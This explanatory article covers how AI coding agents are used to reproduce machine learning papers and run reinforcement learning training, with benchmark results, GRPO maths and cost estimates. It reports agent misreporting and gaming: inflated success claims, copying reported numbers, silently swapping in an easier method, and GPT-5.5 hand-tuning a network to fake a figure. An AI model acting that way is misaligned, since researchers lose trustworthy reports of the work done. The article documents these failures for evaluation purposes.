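# Using AI agents to reproduce machine learning papers and run reinforcement learning training

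## What is being delegated, and why it is hard

A machine learning paper typically proposes a method and reports its score on a test, and other researchers try to reach the same score before they rely on it. This checking can take months of skilled labour, and researchers now hand much of it to coding agents, which are language models that read files, write code and run commands in a loop with little or no human input between steps. They delegate two jobs in particular. Reproduction means obtaining a result consistent with the one a paper reports, using the original code or code rebuilt from the paper. Reinforcement learning training means improving a model by letting it attempt tasks and scoring the attempts, and someone has to launch the runs, watch them and restart them when they fail. Reproducing a paper that proposes a reinforcement learning method involves both jobs.

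How much work a reproduction takes depends on what was released with the paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents reproduce papers, distinguishes three kinds. In a Run reproduction, the code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model has learned) are all published, and the reproducer only has to run them. In a Retrain reproduction, the weights are missing, so the reproducer has to train the model first. In a Reimplement reproduction, the code is missing too, and the reproducer has to write it from the paper's text. Of 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, *RECLAIM* puts 33% in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest reported no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not obtain. The shares are approximate, because a language model sorted the papers and people audited only a smaller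 pool, but in the largest group the reproducer has to train a model.

### The work as a person does it

Reproducing a paper starts with reading it, usually more than once. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) graded papers by how many readings he needed before he had the whole algorithm in code, from one for the clearest to six or more for the worst. The next step is to install the right libraries, in versions that work with each other and with the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The code may be short, since Raff's category for the most difficult algorithms starts at 1,500 lines.

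While writing those lines, the reproducer repeatedly has to make decisions that the paper does not settle. *challenges of spinning up* (2023) is a programmer's account of implementing standard reinforcement learning algorithms from their descriptions. He considered turning somewhat ambiguous mathematics into code valuable practice, but wished he had looked at reference implementations sooner because the descriptions sometimes left out very important details.

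The work slows down after the first version of the code is written. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) tracked his hours while rebuilding a method from OpenAI and DeepMind that trains an agent on human feedback instead of a programmed reward. He planned three months for it as a side project and thought that estimate was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Part of the overrun came from life outside the project. Getting the code to work on even a supposedly simple environment also took four times as long as writing the first version, which he had not expected.

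One fault alone delayed him by a couple of months. His program fed the same observations into two training loops, and he had forgotten to normalize them (rescale them to a standard range) for one of the loops. The program didn't crash, and the accuracy of the network that predicted rewards looked fine, but the training runs did not succeed. He found the cause almost by accident, when he wondered why an unrelated change to the input had helped so much. Later, he fixed a mistake in another component and broke training that had been working, although the accuracy of the predictions looked exactly as before.

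Such faults take a long time to fix because the feedback is slow. A run could take ten hours, which allows about one guess a day. Rahtz was used to trying the first idea that came to mind, as programmers ordinarily do, and he found that a week could pass with nothing solved. He became productive again when he spent longer listing possible causes and started a run only to tell them apart. He also began to write down almost everything, including what he meant to learn from each run, because some bugs could only be found by comparing results days or weeks apart.

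Monitoring the training curves took skill. Rahtz found that policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, showed much earlier than the reward did whether training was making progress. He also missed a bug for several months because he ignored a small, unexplained drop in processing speed.

The project used 442 hours of GPU time, a great deal of CPU time, and about $850 of cloud computing. Some of that went to repeated runs. Near the end he discovered that settings he had trusted worked in only one run out of three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) had described this kind of instability as a general obstacle to interpreting results in the field. His bill was small by research standards. Google Research's *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* (2021) estimated that a convincing test of Rainbow, a method for playing Atari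 games, would take 34,200 GPU hours, based on five runs of five days each for 57 games.

Rahtz was unsure that the months had been well spent. His engineering had improved a lot, but his research ability, which he had meant to improve, had not. His account shows where the hours go, though one person's experience with small networks in 2018 can't establish how many hours a project takes now. Most of what he described is waiting, record-keeping and searching for bugs that produce no error message.

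### What papers leave out

Raff's study is the best-known count of how often a determined reader can reproduce a paper. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 onwards, without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and the results didn't have to match exactly. For example, if a paper reported a 700-fold speed-up, he accepted 300-fold.

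He had not recorded the reasons for his failures, but he recalled four. Some papers used unclear notation or language. Some omitted a step of the algorithm. Some gave a function to optimize without its gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters), and his own derivation did not match their results. Others left out hyperparameters (settings, such as step size, that the researcher chooses before training) or a "minor" detail that mattered a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

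The statistics are consistent with these recollections. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were easier to reproduce, and papers with more equations per page were harder. Raff attributed the effect of equations to readability and found no sign that equation-heavy papers had harder algorithms. Whether a paper came with code made no significant difference to his success, which is reasonable, since he did not look at the code. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. That is a bad sign for training large models, though the tools have changed a lot since 2017.

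For 50 papers, Raff emailed the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. He points out that a reply may also have encouraged him to keep going, so the answers may not explain the whole difference. The results still suggest that for many papers the text alone is not enough, however carefully someone reads it. An agent working from the same text lacks the same information, but a researcher who delegates the coding can still email the authors.

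All of this evidence comes from a single implementer. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that others had already explained in lecture notes, so 63.5% may be too high for the literature as a whole. The NeurIPS 2025 shares suggest that code is easier to find now, but papers still omit other details. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of their 100 chosen papers would take, and could read the figure directly from only 20 of them.

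### One cycle of a coding agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To install a library or start a training run, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop between model and harness in OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work similarly.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to get a paper's evaluation script running. The agent's harness sends the model a prompt containing its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and permissions, and the request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, in this case perhaps a command that starts the script. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. If the output was an error about a missing library,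 the model may now return a command to install it. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call and control goes back to the researcher.

The prompt grows with every cycle of this loop, which matters for long jobs because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When the text passes a threshold, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of another widely used coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. In an overnight reproduction, a rule such as "do not train on the test questions" belongs in that file.

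The other feature is the stopping rule. In the ordinary case described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The closing message is therefore the model's assessment of its own work, and the loop itself doesn't check that assessment against the paper.

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the examples of specifying which commands require a person's approval and which directories the agent may write to. Claude Code can also undo file edits, but it can't undo actions on remote systems or recover the GPU hours used by a mistaken training job.

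The same model can perform differently in different harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. It solved only one task in the first and six in the second, too few for a reliable ratio. The direction of the difference is still plausible because, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains, a harness update can change the tools, how context is handled and when the loop ends. A report that an agent reproduced a paper is therefore incomplete unless it names both the model and the harness.

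### Reinforcement learning for a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its parameters determine how probable each possible next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as the full working and answer to a mathematics question, and the reward is a number that scores it. The update changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. The updated policy then produces new rollouts, and the process repeats.

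The raw reward is a poor guide to how large the change should be, because a correct answer to an easy question carries little information. What matters is whether a rollout did better than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to estimate what to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average of the group serves as the expectation. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage is

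A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

In words: take the answer's reward, subtract the group's average reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. When only the final answer earns a reward, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. With eight answers and a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives these values:

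| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller the spread within a group, the larger the advantages become, so questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves produce the most extreme values.

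For each token, the update divides the token's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the parameters that generated the rollout, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single update. Another term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a policy with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions. The loop drew a batch of questions, sampled 64 answers to each, scored them with a second trained model, computed the advantages, updated the policy once and drew the next batch. The trained policy reached 51.7% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. Many later papers, such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), keep the name GRPO but replace the scoring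 model with a verifier, a program that gives 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. A reader therefore can't tell from "we train with GRPO" alone where the reward comes from.

### Claim, mathematics and code

A researcher who says "I don't really understand this paper" may mean the code, the mathematics of the method, or the claim. Delegating to an agent helps much more with some of these than with others.

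An agent helps most with code. It can find the right library version, write the training script, submit the job and read the error messages, and a researcher can use the result without knowing how the scheduler works. It is less able to help with the kind of fault that took Rahtz months, where the program runs without an error message but produces wrong numbers.

An agent can help with only part of the mathematics. It can turn the GRPO formula into a few lines of Python and explain each symbol. But the formula contains only "std", and the standard deviation has two common definitions, one dividing by G and the other by G − 1. For the group of eight with one correct answer, the correct answer's advantage is 2.65 when dividing by G and 2.47 when dividing by G − 1. With 64 answers, the difference falls below 1%. The choice probably matters little here, but an agent will make many such choices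 without mentioning them, and some will matter more. A researcher who can work out one row of the table by hand can compare it with the program's output. This takes much less understanding than deriving the method, but a researcher who can't do it has to trust the agent's claim that the code implements the formula.

A researcher cannot delegate the choice of which claim to test. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy under majority voting over several answers, but did not make it more likely that at least one of those answers was correct. The paper concludes that the training made correct answers more frequent but did not seem to improve the model's fundamental abilities. If a researcher wants to know whether the method teaches a model to solve new problems, an agent could reproduce the paper's 51.7% score exactly without answering that question.

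Models can extract candidate claims from papers, and Salunkhe and colleagues used one to do so for their benchmark. But a model cannot identify which claim the researcher's next decision depends on unless the researcher specifies it. The agents in that benchmark were told what to test before they started, and the best of them still reproduced only 41% of the papers in the easiest category and 15% in the hardest.

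## How often agents reproduce a paper correctly

Other tests of agents give very different rates. On one where the agent receives code that already runs, the best agent of 2026 solved every task. On a 2025 test where the agent had to write all the code itself, the best agent in the main experiment scored 21%. A researcher deciding whether to delegate a paper has to work out which test is closest to the job. *RECLAIM* is the most useful starting point because Salunkhe and colleagues included papers with and without code, and gave credit for a number only if the agent's own experiment produced it.

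### Results on 100 recent papers

Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed a target result for each of the 100 papers, which is the one number, with its configuration and metric, that a reproduction aims to recover. They chose the configuration that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method of adapting a model that matches images with text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. They also fixed the tolerance, which is how far the new number may be from the reported one and still count as a match. Where a paper stated no tolerance, they allowed 5% of the reported value, which for SharpZO would accept anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%. For about a third of the papers, the agent instead had to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

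The agent received the paper's source text, links to whatever the authors had released, and the target number. It had to work out from the paper which configuration produces that number, install the software, run the experiment within a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU), and write a report. Four models each attempted every paper once in the same simple harness. They were Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and three models with public weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7.

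A fifth model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from 0 to 10. It checked the claims in the agent's report against the logs and output files, and traced each reported number to the command that produced it. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. An attempt scored zero if the agent copied the number from the paper or committed another serious breach.

| Agent | Run: code, data and weights released (34 papers) | Retrain: no weights (33 papers) | Reimplement: no code (33 papers) | All 100 papers |
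| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 |
| All four together | 23% | 22% | 10% | 73 of 400 |

Missing code hurt the agents' results much more than missing weights. Together, the four agents did about equally well whether or not they had to train the model first, but less than half as well when they had to write the method themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 41% with weights and 27% without, a gap small enough to be chance, but its drop from 41% to 12% when the code was missing is too large to be chance.

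These percentages are rough. With 34 papers, the 95% confidence interval around 41% is about 26% to 58%. The grader, which is a model, also makes mistakes. Three people scored the 396 attempts that started, one person per attempt, without seeing the grader's scores. Compared with their verdicts, the grader's had an F1 of 0.82. F1 falls when the grader passes attempts that people failed or fails attempts that people passed. The grader passed 73 attempts, and if the people had also passed 73, about 60 attempts would have been passed by both.

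The choice of agents matters more, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models due to their cost. The table is therefore weak evidence of what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do. It may also overstate the ability of the four tested models, since all four are newer than the papers and may have been trained on the released code.

The tolerance for matching a paper's score can be wider than the improvement the paper reports. One paper proposes a change inside a language model and reports a perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. A 5% tolerance around 25.76 runs from 24.47 to 27.05, which includes the score without the change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash measured 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The grader counted this as a reproduction and noted the narrower gap. Both scores were better than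 the paper's, but the method's advantage had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14, so the match would not have satisfied a researcher deciding whether to adopt the change.

### How the attempts failed

A language model read the record of each attempt and assigned it one main outcome. The categories overlap, so the counts only roughly indicate which problems are common.

| Main outcome | Attempts out of 400 |
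| --- | --- |
| Ran the right experiment, but the number fell outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the target result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment from the one specified | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model, dataset or split | 38 |
| Ended before the experiment produced a number | 31 |
| Spent most of the attempt on installation and build errors | 24 |
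| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number from a released file in place of its own | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The count of 72 is one lower than the grader's 73 because the labelling model put one successful attempt under a different heading.

The largest group of failures, 76 attempts, is also the hardest to interpret. In these, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number that didn't match the paper's. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, randomness in training may have shifted the result, or the paper's number may be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines. Some of the 76 attempts could therefore have correctly shown that a paper's result doesn't reproduce.

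In one of the 63 attempts without a check, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of a paper's baseline, the simpler method that the new one is supposed to beat. The paper reported 61.4% for the baseline, but the agent's version reached only 54.21%. The agent had both numbers and still built the new method on top of the faulty baseline. It finished at 40.82%, against a target of 65.9%. A researcher who had asked for the baseline first would have seen the problem before the agent started on the new method.

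In another attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash swapped the specified method for a different one from the same paper before writing any code, because the other was easier to implement, and reported the number from that method. This kind of substitution is hard to notice from the final report because the agent ran a real experiment that appears in the paper.

Better agents make some errors less often. Together, the two stronger agents rewrote a method without checking it in 20 cases, compared with 43 for the two weaker ones. But the stronger agents measured the wrong released file no less often, partly because releases are inconsistent. For seven papers, the published model's description or settings file did not match the paper. An agent that relies on the release will then measure something the paper did not report.

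Few attempts failed for lack of computing time. Unsuccessful attempts stopped after using 29% of their budget on average, and all the attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU hours available. The 12 most compute-intensive papers had budgets of 96 hours each. The agents made 48 attempts at them, used 6.2% of the time and succeeded once. Compute-intensive papers may also be more complicated, as Salunkhe and colleagues suggest.

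Successful attempts usually stayed close to the authors' code. The agent ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successes, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. The agent sometimes still had to debug that code. One released training script accepted a setting called gamma, with a default of 0.9, but never passed it to the part of the program that needed it, which used 0.5 without warning. Muse Spark 1.2 found and corrected the error, then trained the model with five seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). The average score was 98.90, against 98.89 in the paper. The error resembles the silent faults that delayed Rahtz by months, although here the agent had working code to read.

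### What the agent's own verdict is worth

Each agent ended by stating whether it had reproduced the result. The four agents gave a readable verdict in 359 attempts and claimed success in 128 of them. The grader confirmed 73, so at least 55 of the claims were wrong by its standard.

The worst case was MiniMax-M2.7, which reported 43 successful reproductions. The grader confirmed only 10 of its attempts, so at most 10 of the 43 reports, fewer than one in four, were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, reported 19 successes while the grader confirmed 27. A researcher who kept only the attempts it reported as successful would have discarded at least eight correct reproductions.

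An agent's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked five OpenAI agents after each task how confident they were in their answer. The agents solved 93% of the tasks, but their average confidence was 32.1%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, although that number was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. None of the five could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

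Agents may claim too much or too little, depending on the model. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organizers of a large reproduction challenge at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, told their automated judge to treat agents' self-assessments as untrusted.

### When the code already runs

Nadgir and colleagues asked for those confidence ratings on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks from computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code, data and README file, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. In one task, it must name the study group with the highest median on a heart measurement. The papers come from a website that hosts complete computing environments, and the benchmark's creators had checked that each one could be rerun.

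Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in one harness, and several agents using GPT models solved 38, so accuracy on this test no longer separates the leading agents. Two agents also solved all of a further 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, so the skill extends beyond the original subjects.

High scores on the older version of the benchmark were less trustworthy. Once agents could finish most tasks, Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers. Another 20 tasks let agents get the expected number through an invalid shortcut. In some of these, the answer was in a file that came with the code, so an agent could read it without running anything. Scores stayed near perfect after the researchers corrected or removed these tasks, which makes the current figures more convincing.

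The harness affected the results here too. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the harness in which Opus 4.6 solved every task.

In the logs, when the code broke, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time if they found the cause and made a targeted repair, but 67.8% of the time if they abandoned the released code and wrote their own. The gap was almost the same, 96% against 68%, on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, which suggests that it is not only a result of harder tasks forcing more rewriting. Instructing agents to repair the released code before replacing any of it therefore seems sensible, and it agrees with the pattern in *RECLAIM*.

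Five members of Nadgir and colleagues' team also tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, some of which nobody had confirmed to be reproducible. The agent finished without help in 19 of the 25 sessions that used GPT-5.4. The team had no independent answers to compare with, so they could not tell whether the agent's results were correct.

### When the agent has to write everything

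*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), now a year and a half old, is the best-known test of reproducing papers without their original code. It gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and forbade them to look at that code. The agents had to write their own, along with a script that would run all of it on a fresh machine. The researchers worked with one author of each paper to break the work into 8,316 items that a judge could mark as passed or failed. Each item covers whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match. The final score is the weighted share of items passed.

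The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. An agent can earn points for plausible code on every paper without reproducing the main result of any, so this score does not mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced a fifth of the papers.

*PaperBench* also compares agents with people, which few tests do. Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning worked on a few of the papers, with three separate attempts at each. They could use AI assistants. On three papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The agent led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it improved little after that, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The human figure covers only three papers and uses the best of three attempts at each, so it is an estimate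 of what a good researcher can do. Most researchers would probably score lower, so 100% is the wrong standard for judging agents on this test.

Developers have replaced all of these models since, and a newer score is comparable with 21.0% only if it comes from the same version of the test. The judge and harness should match too. In the cheaper version, *PaperBench Code-Dev*, the judge reads the code and nobody runs it. In the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but that is a judgement about risk, and a researcher can't convert it into a rate of reproducing papers.

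### Reproducing one figure in an hour

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) set a smaller task and trained an agent to do it. They removed one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers to create a set of 310 tasks called Replica. The agent reads the rest of the paper and has 60 minutes and one seventh of a GPU to produce the missing figure. Few modern experiments fit within those limits, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

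A scaled-down experiment can have no exact target to match, so GPT-5.5 judges each attempt using a scoring guide that another model writes for the task. The score is the average of five ratings, each worth up to one point: how closely the figure matches, how well the result supports the claim, whether the experiment is the one in the paper, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it acted honestly. Every agent did worse on recent papers than on older ones, and among machine learning subjects, papers on language were the hardest.

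The trained agent, Faraday, started as Qwen3.6-27B, the model that reproduced 13 of the 100 papers in *RECLAIM*. Falck and colleagues trained it with a variant of GRPO, using the judge's score as the reward. Faraday decides what to test and hands much of the programming to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. The 68 tasks on scientific applications of AI are a fairer test because Faraday had not seen them. It scored higher than both models on 60% of these, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

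One example shows what Faraday's training may have changed. A paper from 2002 trains a small network to produce a regular rhythm, and both agents failed at first to train it. GPT-5.5, working for Faraday, tried to set the network's values by hand to produce the right figure. Faraday stopped this and found settings that made the training work. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a saved version that showed it. The two figures might look alike, but only Faraday's is evidence for the paper's claim.

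Falck and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement through better instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final prompt named the specific mistakes, but the scores barely changed. If this holds more widely, warning an agent in the prompt will not be enough to stop it from taking shortcuts.

These results depend on the judge, which agrees only modestly with people. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts and compared their rankings with each other and with the judge's. The correlation was 0.30 between two experts and 0.19 between the judge and the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as an expert did, compared with 65% for a second expert and 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked tasks on which two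 versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the study included only cases where the judge had already rated Faraday's attempt much better, so whether people would prefer Faraday on average is still unknown.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Benchmark | Authors' code | What the score measures | Best result |
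| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Supplied, and someone had run it | Share of tasks with correct answers | 100% |
| RECLAIM, Run papers | Supplied | Share of papers with a confirmed match | 41% |
| RECLAIM, Reimplement papers | Never released | Share of papers with a confirmed match | 15% |
| PaperBench | Withheld | Weighted share of items passed | 21.0% in the main experiment |
| Replica | Not supplied | Average quality from 0 to 1 | Faraday, ahead of both rivals on 60% of unseen tasks |

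The gap between the Run and Reimplement papers shows that supplying the code explains part of the difference. But agents solve every task in CORE-Bench and fewer than half of the Run papers, even though both come with code. The code for the CORE-Bench papers had already been tested to confirm that it runs. For the Run papers, Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the files were available, but nobody had run the experiments on their cluster, and some standard software packages don't support its processors. The two tests also had no models in common, and CORE-Bench used more expensive ones. These results don't show how much the difference would shrink if Claude or GPT models attempted the Run papers.

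*RECLAIM* scored the same attempts with and without partial credit, and partial credit made DeepSeek-V4-Flash look two to four times as successful. The model reproduced 27% of the papers, but its average grade was 5.13 out of 10. On the papers without code, it reproduced 12% and averaged 4.64. Partial credit is still useful to a researcher who plans to finish the job. On the Retrain papers, Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a sound partial result in 23 of 33 attempts, but only nine of those were full reproductions.

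In *PaperBench*, tripling o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Preventing the agent from stopping early and prompting it to work in small steps had a larger effect, raising o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the same changes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%. In Replica, the short time limit changes the task because the agent has to decide what to leave out.

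### Applying the rates to one paper

If the paper's code runs and directly outputs the number the researcher wants, the task resembles those in CORE-Bench, and a leading agent will probably succeed. The researcher can check whether the code runs by asking the agent to try the smallest example in the release. If nobody has run the code recently, or if it needs a long training run, the *RECLAIM* success rates are a better guide, though a stronger agent may do better. Without code, the best *RECLAIM* agent succeeded on about one paper in seven. A researcher might still give such a paper to an agent to get a first draft, but should expect to finish the work.

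Attempts in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 each on average, including GPU time, which comes to $66 for each confirmed reproduction. An agent with cheaper attempts can cost more per success once its failed attempts are included. MiniMax-M2.7 cost $6.17 per attempt and about $61 per success, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $13.66 per attempt and about $50 per success.

A second attempt is affordable at these prices, and it may be worth using a different harness for it. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues tried with it. This only helps if the researcher can tell which answer is correct.

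The $66 doesn't include that checking, which can cost more than the attempts. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one *PaperBench* attempt in full. Checking one target result takes less time, but someone has to do it for every claimed success. For MiniMax-M2.7, someone would have had to check 43 claims to find at most 10 that were right.

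## Choosing the claim, the target result and the limits of the job

Before an agent starts on a paper, the researcher has to decide which claim to test, the smallest experiment that would still test it, which metric and data to use, how close the result must be to the paper's, how much compute to allow, and what counts as failure. Salunkhe and colleagues made these choices for the agents in *RECLAIM*, but a researcher who delegates a single paper has to make them.

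These decisions come first because an agent that has seen its results can pick the ones that match the paper. A training run produces a score for every saved version of the model, often on several tests, and one of those scores may be close to the paper's by luck. Suppose a method doesn't work, but each variation the agent tries has a 20% chance of falling within the tolerance anyway. After five independent variations, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This can happen without any dishonesty if the agent adjusts the settings until the score looks right and then stops, as people normally do when debugging.

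The job also needs a definition of failure, for the same reason. A run that follows the paper's method but misses the target is evidence about the claim, while a run that crashes or uses up its budget is not. An agent told only to reach a number may treat both as problems to fix and keep changing the settings after a valid negative result.

### DAPO's result and its parts

The work of reproducing a reinforcement learning paper can depend heavily on which claim is chosen. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, modified GRPO and used the modified version to train Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The trained model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. DeepSeek's earlier training of the same model reached 47% with twice as many updates.

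The paper's ablation table breaks down the gain over plain GRPO by showing how the score changes as components are added. The training used the verl library, whose *Recipe* (2025) reports three later reruns.

| Component added | What it changes | Paper | verl rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% | |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | |
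| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% | |
| Soft overlong punishment | Lowers the reward as an answer nears the limit | 41% | 44% |
| Token-level loss | Gives tokens in long and short answers equal weight | 42% | 50% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% | 52% |

The last two components together add nine points in the paper and eight in the reruns, but dynamic sampling accounts for eight of those points in the paper and only two in the reruns. The table lists one rerun per setup, and the 44% run used different GPUs and software, so the reruns aren't enough to show how the gain splits between the two components. A component's effect also depends on the rest of the method. In *VAPO* (2025), which builds on PPO, token-level loss added seven points, and removing Clip-Higher lowered the score from 60 to 46.

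A researcher who chose "dynamic sampling adds eight points" as the claim would therefore be asking an agent to reproduce a difference that did not appear in verl's reruns. A 5% tolerance on the headline score would not help, because the accepted range of 47.5% to 52.5% includes verl's 50% without dynamic sampling. For a claim about one component, the target should be the difference between runs with and without it, and the tolerance has to be smaller than that difference. The tolerance also has to allow for variation between seeds, which can be measured only by repeating runs.

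The target result should define the metric as precisely as the number to reach. For AIME, that means specifying 32 attempts per problem, the paper's sampling settings, and a rule for which saved version of the policy to score. Without that rule, an agent can score every version and report the best. Training reward can't replace the AIME score, because Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often correlated little with accuracy on held-out questions.

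### What the full run would cost

ByteDance Seed's *DAPO* project page lists the hardware as 128 H20 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues used for an H100, they would cost $256 an hour. The largest budget in *RECLAIM*, 96 GPU-hours, would run all 128 for 45 minutes.

The total depends on the running time, which verl's guide does not give. In each training round, the policy generates at least 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Assuming half an hour per round and 300 rounds, training takes 150 hours and uses 19,200 GPU-hours, or about $38,000. Running all six rows of the ablation table once would cost about $230,000. verl links to a training record for each rerun, and the researcher should replace the assumed times with recorded ones before relying on the estimate.

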